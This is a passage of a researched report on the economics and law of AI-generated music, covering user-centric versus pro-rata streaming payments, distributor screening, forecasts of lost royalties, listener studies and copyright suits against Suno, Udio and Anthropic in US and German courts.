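Suppose a service has two subscribers who each put £7 into the pool. Ann plays 100 tracks in a month, all by one folk singer. Ben leaves generated sleep music on every night and plays 900 tracks. Under pro-rata payment, the singer has 10% of the streams and receives £1.40, and the uploader of the sleep music receives £12.60. Under user-centric payment, the singer and the uploader each receive £7.

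The strongest case for the change is that the bot in the earlier example could direct no more than the £7 its own subscription adds to the pool, so the fraudster would lose £3 a month instead of making £62. The change would not stop a fraudster who hijacks other people's accounts, because someone else pays for those subscriptions.

User-centric payment would do less about generated music that people really listen to. If every subscriber gave 3% of their plays to generated tracks, other musicians would lose 3% under either system. The singer gains in the example because Ann never plays generated music and Ben plays a great deal of music. Under user-centric payment, human musicians whose fans leave their records on all day would lose money for the same reason that Ben's sleep music does.

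### Distributors and the DistroKid dispute

Almost all generated tracks reach streaming services through distributors. To see whether distributors check what they receive, Wu and colleagues invented artists, generated 88 songs with Suno, Udio and two free systems, and sent eight songs to each of 11 distributors in November and December 2025. Five of the 11 had policies against AI music, but four of those five approved all eight songs. Two distributors rejected 15 songs between them, neither because the songs were AI-generated. The distributors accepted the other 73, and the streaming services rejected very few of those. Only two distributors, Amuse and Landr, identified any of the songs as generated, and both allow AI music. The researchers took their songs down afterwards.

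Distributors have little financial reason to be stricter. DistroKid, a US company, charged $24.99 a year in the researchers' comparison and took no share of royalties, so its income depends on how many customers it has, not on whether anyone plays their music. Wu and colleagues suggest charging by the track. At the $9.99 per track that CD Baby charged, 6,000 songs would cost almost $60,000, but a musician releasing ten songs a year would pay about $100 instead of $25. They also suggest checking uploaders' identities, which only three of 18 distributors on one industry list do.

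Universal sued DistroKid in Delaware on September 15, 2026, calling it an "AI-slop pipeline", as Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'* reports. The complaint covers 1,000 recordings and alleges that DistroKid kept distributing unauthorised sped-up and slowed-down versions of Universal's music, and that it flooded streaming services with AI slop while presenting itself as an opponent of it. Universal says the case is not about clearly labelled AI music, according to *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026). After the lawsuit, DistroKid began removing tracks, and *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reported complaints from human artists who said it had removed theirs.

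In October, Universal and Sony filed a motion in a Manhattan federal court seeking evidence from DistroKid for their case against Suno. DistroKid is not a party to that case, and the motion was not a second lawsuit, as some headlines called it. The labels want to show that generated music harms the market for human recordings, a theory known as market dilution, but Suno does not track its songs once customers export them. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reported that DistroKid had delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one major streaming service in six months, more than half of everything that service received. The labels asked for monthly counts of the tracks DistroKid's software had flagged as AI-generated, and for the royalties those tracks had earned. Actual payments would be better evidence than the Chicago estimate, which was inferred from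 play counts, but they would still leave out any generated tracks that DistroKid's software missed.

On December 4 DistroKid asked the Delaware court to dismiss Universal's suit. It called the claim that it lacks adequate filters "flat-out wrong" and accused Universal of trying to hinder a competitor. Universal's reply is due on January 15, 2027.

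## Lost commissions and forecasts of lost income

Generated tracks on Spotify reduce each musician's royalties by a fraction of one per cent, but when an advertiser generates a jingle, one composer loses the whole fee. Much of the work at stake is commissioned like this, and the fees matter to many musicians. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (Bhargava, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 census in which UK musicians earned an average of £20,700 a year from music, and 43% earned under £14,000. Losing five £500 commissions would cut that average income by 12%.

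### Jobs a generator can replace outright

The market most exposed to AI is probably library music, also called stock music. Television producers, advertisers and video makers license these ready-made tracks because commissioning a composer would cost too much. They usually want a particular mood and running time, and seldom care who wrote the piece. *AI and Music*, a study by the German consultancy Goldmedia, cites a forecast that worldwide sales of stock music will grow from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2028. Goldmedia expected AI to shift income away from human composers without reducing that growth. The film composer Michael Beckmann told the consultants that AI already worked well for the musical "carpeting" under TV documentaries, and that people starting out in badly paid jobs were losing them.

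Generators also suit games because they can keep producing music and change it as the player moves from exploring to fighting, whereas a composer delivers a fixed set of pieces. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) forecasts that generated soundtracks will spread through games, series and films, except in big productions that want a famous composer's name.

Video makers on social media could get cheap music before AI generators became good. Meta, for example, has offered its users a free music library since 2017. Berklee (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors, and found that social platforms had overtaken traditional libraries as the main source of music for video. A library composer whose income has fallen since 2023 may therefore have lost customers to a free catalogue rather than to AI.

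The effect on demos and session work is harder to assess. A songwriter may hire a singer and a few players to record a rough version of a song to pitch, and a generator can now produce a recording of the same lyrics with vocals and full-band backing in a minute or two. Goldmedia thought that better digital instruments could mean fewer jobs for session players, but neither consultancy estimated the loss of session fees or demo work.

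Lost commissions are hard to count because nobody records them. Suppose a documentary producer needs twelve background pieces. If she uses a library, she pays for a licence, the broadcaster reports the pieces to a collecting society, and their composers receive royalties when the programme airs. If she generates them with AI, she pays for a subscription and there is no composer to report. The library composers never learn that the programme existed. Researchers can count a generated track's plays on a streaming service and calculate what other musicians lost, but here they would have to ask the producer what she would otherwise have used, and she might have hired someone or used free music.

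### Cheap background music before AI

Streaming services were already cutting the cost of background music before AI music generators arrived. The journalist Liz Pelly documented the practice at Spotify in *Harper's Magazine* and in her book *Mood Machine* (2025). Under Spotify's Perfect Fit Content programme, production companies supplied instrumental tracks that cost it less than ordinary recordings, and the tracks filled playlists for sleeping, studying and relaxing. The musicians who made them typically took a flat fee, gave up ownership and appeared under invented names.

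An independent pianist who lost a place on a sleep playlist this way could not easily have found out why, because outsiders could see only an unfamiliar artist with a great many streams. But the programme at least paid the musicians who played on the replacement tracks. A service that filled the same playlists with generated music would save that fee too, and a technology company told PMP Strategy that this could raise services' margins considerably.

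### The 24% forecast

CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, announced in *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024) that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. CISAC commissioned the study from PMP Strategy and said its purpose was "to show the enormous value" of copyright works to AI companies.

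PMP Strategy's forecast counts only the money that collecting societies handle, which goes to songwriters, composers and publishers. It leaves out commission fees, session pay and performers' royalties on recordings. If an advertiser generates a jingle with AI instead of paying a composer £500 to write one, the forecast includes the composer's lost broadcast royalties but not the lost fee.

PMP Strategy first projected that collections would grow from €10 billion in 2023 to €16 billion in 2028 without generative AI. It then estimated how much of each type of income AI-generated music would replace by 2028: 30% of digital income, 22% of income from television and radio, 22% from live and background music, and 21% from CDs and video. Applying those rates to the projected income gave a total loss of about €4 billion a year.

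The replacement rates are judgements that PMP Strategy drew from interviews and workshops with industry experts and with collecting societies, which had an interest in a high number. The firm assumed that by 2028 AI-generated tracks would earn 20% of the revenue of traditional streaming services, about 60% of music library revenue, and 57% of what businesses spend on music across video, social media, shops and advertising.

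The streaming estimate can be reconstructed from the published numbers. Without AI, streaming services would take in about €55.6 billion in 2028, and songwriters and publishers would receive 8.2% of it, or €4.56 billion. With AI, PMP Strategy expected a slightly larger market of €57 billion but a share of only 6.4%, or €3.65 billion. The difference is €0.9 billion, a fifth of the amount without AI. The dilution formula gives almost exactly the same loss if generated tracks take 20% of streams, so the streaming forecast is effectively the same as the 20% assumption.

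Music streaming therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the total. The other €2.9 billion or so comes from television, radio, social media, games and public places, where there is little data to check the rates against. The table shows how the 24% changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption for 2028 | Loss on music streaming | Loss on everything else | Share of the €16bn at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
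| As PMP Strategy forecast | €0.9bn | €2.9bn | 24% |
| Generated tracks take 3% of streaming | €0.1bn | €2.9bn | 19% |
| Other losses are half as large | €0.9bn | €1.5bn | 15% |
| Both changes | €0.1bn | €1.5bn | 10% |

The 24% loss is relative to a future without AI, so even the full loss would not mean that songwriters earned less than before. After subtracting it, PMP Strategy still forecast that collections would rise from €10 billion to about €12 billion.

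Goldmedia had reached a similar figure earlier, in a study for the collecting society GEMA and its French counterpart, SACEM. It forecast that generative AI would put up to 27% of music creators' revenues in Germany and France at risk by 2028, or €950 million that year. Its consultants also estimated the share of each type of royalty that AI would replace and subtracted it from a projection without AI. They drew on 16 expert interviews and the societies' data.

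HBS Economics (2025) then built on both studies to forecast a 28% loss for the Danish music industry by 2030. It expected 76% of Danish music income to be digital by then, 15% to come from television and radio, 6% from background music and 3% from CDs and video. Multiplying those shares by PMP Strategy's four rates gives 28%. The Danish figure is higher because a larger share of Danish music income is digital. It adds no new evidence about how much AI will replace, so the similarity of the three forecasts is little reason for extra confidence in them.

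### What has happened since

PMP Strategy expected generated music to replace human music worth 5% of streaming revenue in 2025. The University of Chicago researchers estimated generated music's share of Spotify royalties at about 0.3% in early 2026, and Deezer counted it at no more than 3% of streams, most of them fraudulent. The Spotify figure would have to grow sixtyfold in about two years to reach the 18% that PMP Strategy forecast for 2028. So far the streaming part of the forecast looks far too high.

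Collecting societies' income has also held up. Music collections rose by 7.2% in 2024 to €12.59 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reported a further rise of just over 11% in collections for creators of all kinds, although a one-off effect at the US collecting body for songwriters' streaming royalties inflated that figure. PMP Strategy's projection implied growth of about 10% a year without AI and about 4% with it. Actual growth has been closer to the rate without AI, although price rises and busy concert seasons can hide losses elsewhere.

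Record companies are growing too. Their worldwide revenue rose 6.4% in 2025 to $31.7 billion, according to *Music Industry Hits Record $31.7B as Artists Go Direct-to-Fan* (Beach, 2026). The US labels' trade body, RIAA (2026), reported 6.9% growth for the first half of 2026 and an increase in synchronisation income, which film, television, game and advertising companies pay to use existing recordings. Synchronisation income is the official figure closest to the market for commissioned music, but it covers only recordings that the labels own. It includes payments from companies such as a car maker that wants a famous song and would not have generated one instead, and it leaves out businesses such as a local garage that used to hire a composer.

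### Earnings, jobs and surveys

Labour statistics cover fees as well as royalties, so they could in principle pick up lost commissions. The economist Makridis, in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, examined what happened to artistic occupations in the United States after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He ranked the occupations using an index of how many of their tasks a language model could perform or help with, and then compared how their pay, employment and hours changed:

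effect = change in more exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

If pay rose by 4% in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. Makridis used employers' payroll data, household surveys, which capture freelancers better than payroll data, and a panel survey that asked workers about their use of AI. The data ran from 2017 to 2024, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Post-ChatGPT* (2026).

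Makridis found no sharp relative fall in earnings. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, he explained that most estimates were close to zero and a few were slightly positive. Some estimates showed weaker employment growth in the more exposed occupations, but this result changed with the method. Hours responded more clearly than pay, and he suggested that artists may be doing more drafts and experiments without earning more for them.

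This is good evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay by 2024, but weak evidence about musicians. The index measures exposure to language models, which write lyrics but do not produce audio, and Suno had existed for only about a year when the data ended. The summary also gives no separate result for musicians, many of whom could be in the less exposed group because language models cannot play instruments. In that case, if audio generators had reduced musicians' income, the more exposed occupations would have looked better off by comparison.

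Surveys of musicians have mostly asked about worry. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026) described a survey of more than 2,630 members of PRS for Music, the British collecting society, in which 79% were worried about competition from AI music, up five percentage points since 2023. Worry can be much more common than experience. In Goldmedia's autumn 2023 survey of about 15,000 GEMA and SACEM members, 71% feared that AI could leave music creators unable to make a living, but only 26% thought AI music was increasingly replacing human music, and 38% disagreed. Only 5.2% of the two societies' members replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

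In a survey of about 600 British photographers by their professional association, 58% said they had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Yet respondents also reported a 10% rise in income over the year. If musicians are in a similar position, many could be losing jobs while average earnings stay level, and those losses would not show up in the averages in Makridis's data. A survey that asked musicians how many jobs they had lost, and what each had paid, would be more useful than another survey about their fears.

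### Do listeners care?

How much work generators replace also depends on whether audiences accept the music. Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement summarised three studies of audience acceptance in ProMarket. In surveys from 2018 and 2021, before most people had used generative AI, a majority were not averse to music made with it. In a 2024 experiment with electronic dance music, telling listeners that songs or playlists were AI-generated did not lower their ratings, whether or not the music had vocals.

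The third study, also from 2024, compared human-made and generated songs in pop and electronic dance music. The researchers told some participants where the songs came from, left others to guess, and measured how much people liked the songs and what they would pay to listen. On average, participants said they were more likely to replay the generated songs. When they knew a song was generated, they were less likely to want to replay it and would pay less for it, mainly among pop listeners.

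In two experiments, Sarah Wu of Stanford University and Kevin Holmes of Reed College asked 399 Americans whether they imagined a story while hearing instrumental clips, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. The first experiment used six pieces by human composers, who were not named. People who suspected a computer had written a piece were less likely to imagine a story. Dull music might simply sound computer-made, so in the second experiment Wu and Holmes assigned the labels themselves. They played four human pieces and four generated ones, and labeled each as human or AI. The AI label led to fewer and less engaging stories, even when a human had written the piece.

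Unlabelled generated music therefore seems able to compete with human music on sound alone, at least in pop and dance. Labels would protect pop singers somewhat, because their listeners care who is singing. They would probably do less for people who make dance or study music. The label did not hurt the dance playlists, and someone who wants background noise may not be imagining a story.

AI labels would do even less for commissioned work. Someone who generates music for an advertisement already knows that AI made it. Viewers might mind, but they would not see a label on Spotify, and an advertiser would hesitate only if it had to tell them. The experiments also measured ratings and small payments over a short session, so they are weak evidence of what people will do with a monthly subscription.

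### Musicians who use the tools

Many musicians use AI themselves. Moises' *Professional Musicians Lead AI Adoption* (2026) reports a survey of 1,525 musicians in which 78% of the professionals had used AI for music-related work in the previous year, a higher rate than among amateurs. Moises sells AI music software, and the figure measures use, not income. Goldmedia's earlier survey found that 35% of GEMA and SACEM members had used AI, rising to about half of those who wrote for advertising or music libraries, the most threatened markets. Most users who answered a further question said AI contributed less than a quarter of their creative work, and 78% planned to keep using it.

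These musicians presumably benefit, if only by saving time. Suppose a library composer writes ten pieces a week at £100 each, and AI lets her write twenty. Her weekly income doubles to £2,000 if she can sell them all at the old price. But her competitors have the same software, and if the extra supply pushes the price down to £50, she writes twice as many pieces for the same £1,000 and her customers benefit from the lower price. Makridis's finding that hours responded more than pay would fit the second case, although he did not test it for composers.

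When a singer masters her own record with AI software instead of hiring a mastering engineer, she saves the fee and the engineer loses it. Goldmedia listed mixing and mastering among the vulnerable trades. The theatre and film composer Michael Haves told Goldmedia that musicians who work with AI could deliver faster than those who don't, which matters in television. He expected that advantage to last only until directors began generating the music themselves.

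## What copyright courts have decided about training on music

No American court has yet ruled on whether an AI firm may train a music generator on unlicensed recordings. A court in Munich ruled against Suno in July 2026, but its judgment is not final.

### The labels' claim against Suno

The labels' first suit against Suno, in a Massachusetts federal court, covers 560 recordings. Universal and Sony have pursued it alone since Warner settled. They claim that Suno infringed their copyrights by copying the recordings to train its models. They do not currently claim that Suno's songs infringe, although they could if the evidence shows that the songs "directly or indirectly recapture" parts of their recordings, as Music Business Worldwide reported.

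The labels have little choice, because the copyright in a sound recording does not cover imitation. Suno told the court that some of the people in the record industry who lobbied for federal protection also feared lawsuits against any new record in the general style of an old one. In 1971 Congress therefore banned the copying of recordings but left soundalikes legal. The rule also allowed Taylor Swift to re-record albums whose original recordings someone else owned.

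Suno's songs still appear in the case as evidence of copying. Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* lists outputs that resembled Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You" and Bill Haley's "Rock Around the Clock". Some Suno songs also contained recognisable producer tags, the short audio signatures that producers put on their tracks, which a model is unlikely to generate unless it trained on those producers' records. This evidence matters less now that Suno has conceded that its training data presumably included the labels' music, and the main dispute is over fair use.

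### Suno's defence and the four factors

Suno argues that its engineers copied music only as an intermediate step, to analyse it, that nobody hears the copies, and that the resulting songs are new. It relies on cases such as *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which the court allowed Google to scan whole library books to build a search index, and *Sega v. Accolade*, which is closer to Suno's position because the final products competed. Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and the court ruled that this was fair use.

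In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had copied a rival's summaries of legal cases to train a competing search tool. After that ruling, Suno could no longer correctly say, as it had in 2024, that courts had always allowed such copying when the final product did not infringe. Ross appealed.

Suno's other main point is that nobody owns a genre or style. It adds that it blocks prompts that name an artist.

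US judges weigh four factors to decide fair use. Neither side has filed its full arguments yet, so the table draws on earlier filings, mainly Suno's first answer and Sony Music Entertainment's *Complaint* (2026) against Udio.

| Factor | The labels | The AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Commercial, and the output serves the same purpose as the recordings | Copying out of public view, to build a tool for making new music |
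| Nature of the work | Recordings are creative works, which copyright protects most strongly | The model learns how styles work, and nobody owns a style |
| Amount copied | Whole recordings, including their key expressive features | Courts have allowed the copying of whole works for analysis |
| Effect on the market | Generated music replaces recordings, and unlicensed training undercuts a market for licences | The law does not protect labels from competition by songs that copy nothing |

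Suno probably has a weaker case on the first factor than chatbot makers do. Two judges have called training language models on books highly transformative, meaning that it put the books to a new use. But in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court asked whether the new use shares the purpose of the original. People use a chatbot trained on novels to write emails and computer code, while a music generator produces only music. Sony quotes Udio's co-founder David Ding, who wanted to create music that "sounds indistinguishable" from the work of professional producers.

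One of Udio's main investors told the government in 2023 that generative AI is practical only if firms can train on an enormous amount of content, much of it under copyright. Both sides could use this statement on the third factor. Sony cites it to show how much Udio depended on other people's recordings, but Udio could cite it to show that it copied no more than it needed.

Suno dismisses the labels' warnings about the market as the usual complaint of established firms. It points out that musicians campaigned against records in the 1930s, the American Federation of Musicians tried to ban synthesisers in the 1960s, and a branch of the British Musicians' Union voted against drum machines in the 1980s. But all three complaints came from working musicians rather than firms, and the first was about the labels' own product. The examples also don't show that the musicians were wrong about losing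 work, since recorded music did replace many live orchestras.

### Market dilution

To assess the fourth factor, courts have usually looked for a copy that replaces the original, such as a pirated novel that someone reads instead of buying the book. Under the theory of market dilution, outputs that copy nothing also count. If a model trained on country records helps people release a million new country songs, every existing country record has more competition, and that counts as harm caused by the training.

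Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed within days of each other in June 2025 about whether copyright law protects authors from competition by AI-generated works. In both cases, authors had sued over the use of their books to train language models. Judge William Alsup rejected the theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competing writers, and said copyright law does not exist "to protect authors against competition".

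Judge Vincent Chhabria disagreed with him in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He thought that teaching children was nothing like selling a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time, and that dilution would often decide these cases against the AI firms. Meta won anyway because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, so Chhabria's remarks did not determine the result. Neither judge's ruling binds Judge Dennis Saylor, who is hearing the case against Suno.

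The U.S. Copyright Office took a position close to Chhabria's in a pre-publication report in May 2025. It admitted that this was "uncharted territory", but noted that the law refers to any effect on the market. It was concerned about the speed and scale at which AI systems produce material, and mentioned diluted royalty pools as one form of harm.

The technology trade group Chamber of Progress set out the opposing case in National Law Review's *Universal Music Group May Have Admitted "Dilution" Theory in Copyright Infringement Case* (2026). It quotes the law professor Edward Lee, who argues that the theory would treat every output as an injury to every work in the training data. Authors would then have a claim against whole genres they do not own. This is a serious problem for the theory in music, where many songs share chords, rhythms and forms.

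### What would prove dilution in music

Music is a better test of the dilution theory than books because streaming royalties come out of a shared pool, which makes the loss easy to calculate. The difficulty for the labels is that AI music's share of listening is small. In March 2026 Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, told investors that the company saw no sign that AI dilution was a material issue for its revenue, and he put organic listening to AI content at less than 0.5%. Suno's lawyers read his comments out in court, and a magistrate judge refused to stop Suno from seeking the data behind them.

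Nash's figure agrees with the University of Chicago estimate that generated tracks earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties. Both sides have incentives, since Nash had a reason to reassure investors and Universal's lawyers have a reason to alarm a judge. The labels can reply that future growth matters because courts also consider what would happen if everyone did the same thing, but they would need better forecasts than the music industry has produced so far.

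The labels would also have to show that the copying caused the loss. Suno's songs are only part of the generated music on streaming services, which is one reason the labels want DistroKid's records. If a generator trained only on licensed music would have added just as many songs, the unlicensed copying did not cause the dilution. Suno's models trained on Warner's licensed catalogue could provide evidence of this, unless the labels are right that those models also learned from the outputs of older, unlicensed models.

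Chhabria wrote that AI-generated books would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales but could prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. In music, those most at risk of losing listeners are probably musicians who record sleep and study music, rather than the stars whose hits the labels have used as examples. Some of the best evidence of dilution may therefore come from musicians whose recordings are not part of the labels' case.

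The labels' second argument about the market does not depend on dilution. Sony says Udio's licensing deals prove that a market for training data exists, and that unlicensed training damages it. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as harm. They considered the argument circular, because a firm owes a fee only if training requires permission. But the labels can point to several deals for music, which makes their argument stronger than the authors' was.

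### Where the American cases stand

The two generators face a growing number of lawsuits, and the labels and Tony Justice, an independent country singer, have got furthest against them.

| Suit | Filed | Works | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno | June 2024 | 560 recordings | Fair use motions due June 22, 2027 |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno | September 2026 | 60,202 recordings | Suno asked for a pause on October 30, 2026 |
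| Justice v. Suno | June 2025 | Songs and recordings by independent musicians | Judge allowed three of four claims in August 2026 |
| Sony v. Udio | June 2024 | A sample of Sony's recordings | Judge refused in June 2026 to add more recordings |
| Sony v. Udio | July 2026 | 30,117 recordings | Udio answered the complaint |

Judge Saylor issued two orders in the first Suno case on August 18, 2026. In one, he allowed the labels to claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", which they say hides the address of each media file. US law prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Suno argued that the cipher controls copying, not access, because anyone can watch YouTube for free. Saylor said he could not decide this without evidence of how the cipher and the downloading tools work. Suno could lose this claim even if it wins on fair use.

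His other order kept the 61,026 recordings identified by fingerprinting out of the case. The maximum damages for wilful infringement are $150,000 per work, or $84 million for 560 recordings. Adding the other recordings would have raised the maximum to more than $9 billion. Saylor wrote that the size of an alleged infringement is no defence, but that Suno deserved a prompt decision on fair use. He suggested a separate suit for the additional recordings.

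PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) describes a complaint filed on September 18. The maximum damages for its 60,202 recordings are again about $9 billion, while Suno's investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June. The claim for bypassing the cipher could add up to $2,500 per recording, or about $150 million in total, if Suno bypassed it once for each. Suno has said it will retire its older models, but that would not be enough to escape liability if the court accepts the labels' allegation that version 6 was also trained on unlicensed music.

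Besides fair use, Suno pleads copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use a copyright to control more than it covers. PayAuthors reports that Suno says the labels are trying to extend a monopoly over music.

Suno wanted a prompt decision, but a ruling on fair use is unlikely before the second half of 2027. The litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World gave January 8, 2027 as the deadline for fair use motions, and PayAuthors reports that on October 30 Saylor moved it to June 22, 2027.

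Tony Justice, a full-time truck driver with a song that has more than 8 million streams, sued Suno and Udio in June 2025, arguing that the labels' cases left independent artists out. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno* describes the proposed class as independent artists, songwriters and producers whose work has been on streaming services since January 2021. Unlike the labels, Justice claims that Suno's outputs infringe. That claim is easier for him because he and his companies also own compositions, whose copyright does cover imitation of a tune.

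Justice has not identified any Suno song that copies one of his. His complaint gives about 100 examples of Suno songs that resemble other people's music, and in August 2026 Saylor found it plausible that Suno had also produced songs resembling Justice's. Justice will need better evidence later in the case. In the United States, musicians generally have to register a work before they can sue over it, and must have registered it early to claim fixed statutory damages, so many independent musicians could get little from a class action even if Justice wins.

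Sony is the only major label still suing Udio, after Universal and Warner settled. Sony says an analysis of Udio's training data found hundreds of thousands of Sony recordings. Udio admits it took audio from YouTube but says the copying was fair use and caused no provable injury. If it loses, it asks the court to award as little as $200 per work, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was quintessential fair use*. At that rate, damages for the 30,117 recordings in Sony's second suit would be about $6 million, compared with a maximum of about $4.5 billion.

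More recently, a group of independent artists led by the songwriter David Woulard sued both firms in Illinois in October 2025, and Round Hill Music sued Suno in California in August 2026 for damages it says could exceed $1 billion. *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that Elvis Presley's rights holders sued Suno on November 6, about two weeks after they sued Anthropic. Eminem's publisher has also sued Suno, and Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the Presley and Eminem plaintiffs are seeking hundreds of millions of dollars, partly over imitation of the artists' voices.

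The first fair use ruling on training and music may come from a case about a chatbot. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) describes a motion by Universal, Concord and ABKCO over the lyrics to 499 songs, which they say Anthropic used to train Claude. Anthropic says the training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude reproduces. The publishers answer that Anthropic undermined its defence by saying it had no particular need for their lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). The publishers' argument would be harder to use against Suno, which could not have built its product without music.

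The judge, Eumi Lee, held two hearings in October 2026. At the first she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics by an AI might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At the second she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). No fair use ruling in the case had appeared by early December. The publishers' separate claims over more than 20,000 songs failed in early November, though the judge let them try again.

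### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA sued Suno in January 2025 over six well-known songs: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". It chose so few to keep the evidence manageable, according to Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit*. GEMA represents songwriters, composers and publishers, so the case concerned compositions, covering their melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement but not their lyrics.

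For its evidence, GEMA gave Suno each song's title, its original lyrics and a musical style, with no instructions about the tune. It repeated the same prompt between four and 176 times per song and submitted the most similar outputs, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs or that it had ripped them from YouTube.

The Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno on July 31, 2026. It found that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained the songs. The judges inferred that the model had memorised the music because the matches were too long and complex to be chance. Suno argued that its model holds only mathematical patterns, but the court said a copy need not be a separate audio file, as long as a machine can make the work perceptible again. It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also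 discard part of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno kept these models on German servers, so the court treated the storage as copying in Germany.

The comparison with an MP3 is imperfect because an MP3 plays the same song every time, whereas GEMA had to repeat one prompt 176 times. Its prompts also included the full lyrics, which researchers have found especially effective at getting models to reproduce memorised songs. If only one of the 176 attempts had produced a match, the rate would be about 0.6%. The court's reasoning depends only on whether the song is in the model, not on how often the model reproduces it.

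Suno blamed GEMA's prompts for the similar outputs. The judges considered the prompts simple and open-ended, and held Suno responsible because it had chosen the training data and designed the model. In *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Morrison Foerster expects this finding to be a focus of any appeal. The court also held that merely offering the generator to the public infringed the composers' rights.

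GEMA did lose one of its claims because of the 176 attempts. German law lets composers control "making available" a work, which means letting people access it whenever they choose. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), drawing on the judgment, explains that the court doubted that someone who might need 176 attempts had such access. GEMA won instead under a broader right of communication to the public.

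Most unusually, the court ruled on training that took place in the United States. German law lets collecting societies combine their claims against one infringer in a single court, and the judges read this to include acts abroad. Labels and publishers could not use the same route, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The court then applied US law itself and found that all four fair use factors weighed against Suno. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because nobody had shown in those cases that the models produced close copies of the books. It also treated bypassing YouTube's cipher as bad faith, and cited YouTube tutorials on making covers of famous songs with Suno as evidence of market harm.

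American judges do not have to follow a German court on US law. The Munich reasoning would also do little for the labels, because it depends on outputs that closely resembled the songs, and the labels do not currently claim that Suno's outputs infringe. It would help Justice and the music publishers more.

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs, even for training in the United States, to disclose its use of them since July 2023, and to pay damages, which the court has not yet set. According to Complete Music Update, Suno must in practice either stop using GEMA's whole repertoire or license it, since GEMA could bring the same case over other songs. The judges refused to refer the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. Suno said it was considering its options, including an appeal.

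GEMA had already won a similar case against OpenAI in the same court in November 2025, over song lyrics in ChatGPT. The judges also found there that the model had memorised the works and that storing them was copying. Lyrics are easier to compare than music, and that case did not require a fair use analysis. According to Pajović's *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, the court recognised that removing particular works from a trained model is hard but still expected measures such as filters or retraining. OpenAI has appealed. Both rulings come from the same court, so the second adds little independent support to the first, and a higher court could overturn the reasoning behind both.

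### Training under EU and UK law

EU law allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. For online material, the opt-out should be machine-readable. The Munich court divided training into two steps. The exception can cover the first, copying songs and converting them into a format the model can analyse, but not the second, memorising them. Suno lost both because it had memorised the songs and because it had bypassed YouTube's cipher and so lacked lawful access.

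By this reasoning, a firm that obtained its recordings lawfully, respected opt-outs and built a model that memorised nothing could train on European music for free. Musicians who object would have to opt out, but many do not control the rights, and an opt-out may not protect those who do. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court ruled on a photographer's case against LAION, the non-profit that later released the largest music dataset. Reed Smith reports that the ruling favoured users of the data, and that a rights holder's opt-out was not necessarily machine-readable enough to count.

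Suno also argued that complying with the EU's AI Act was enough. The Act requires developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Munich court disagreed because the Act creates no new exception to copyright. In March 2026, the EU's Court of Justice heard a Hungarian case, *Like Company v Google*, that raises some of the same questions about training and outputs. German courts will have to follow the EU court's answers.

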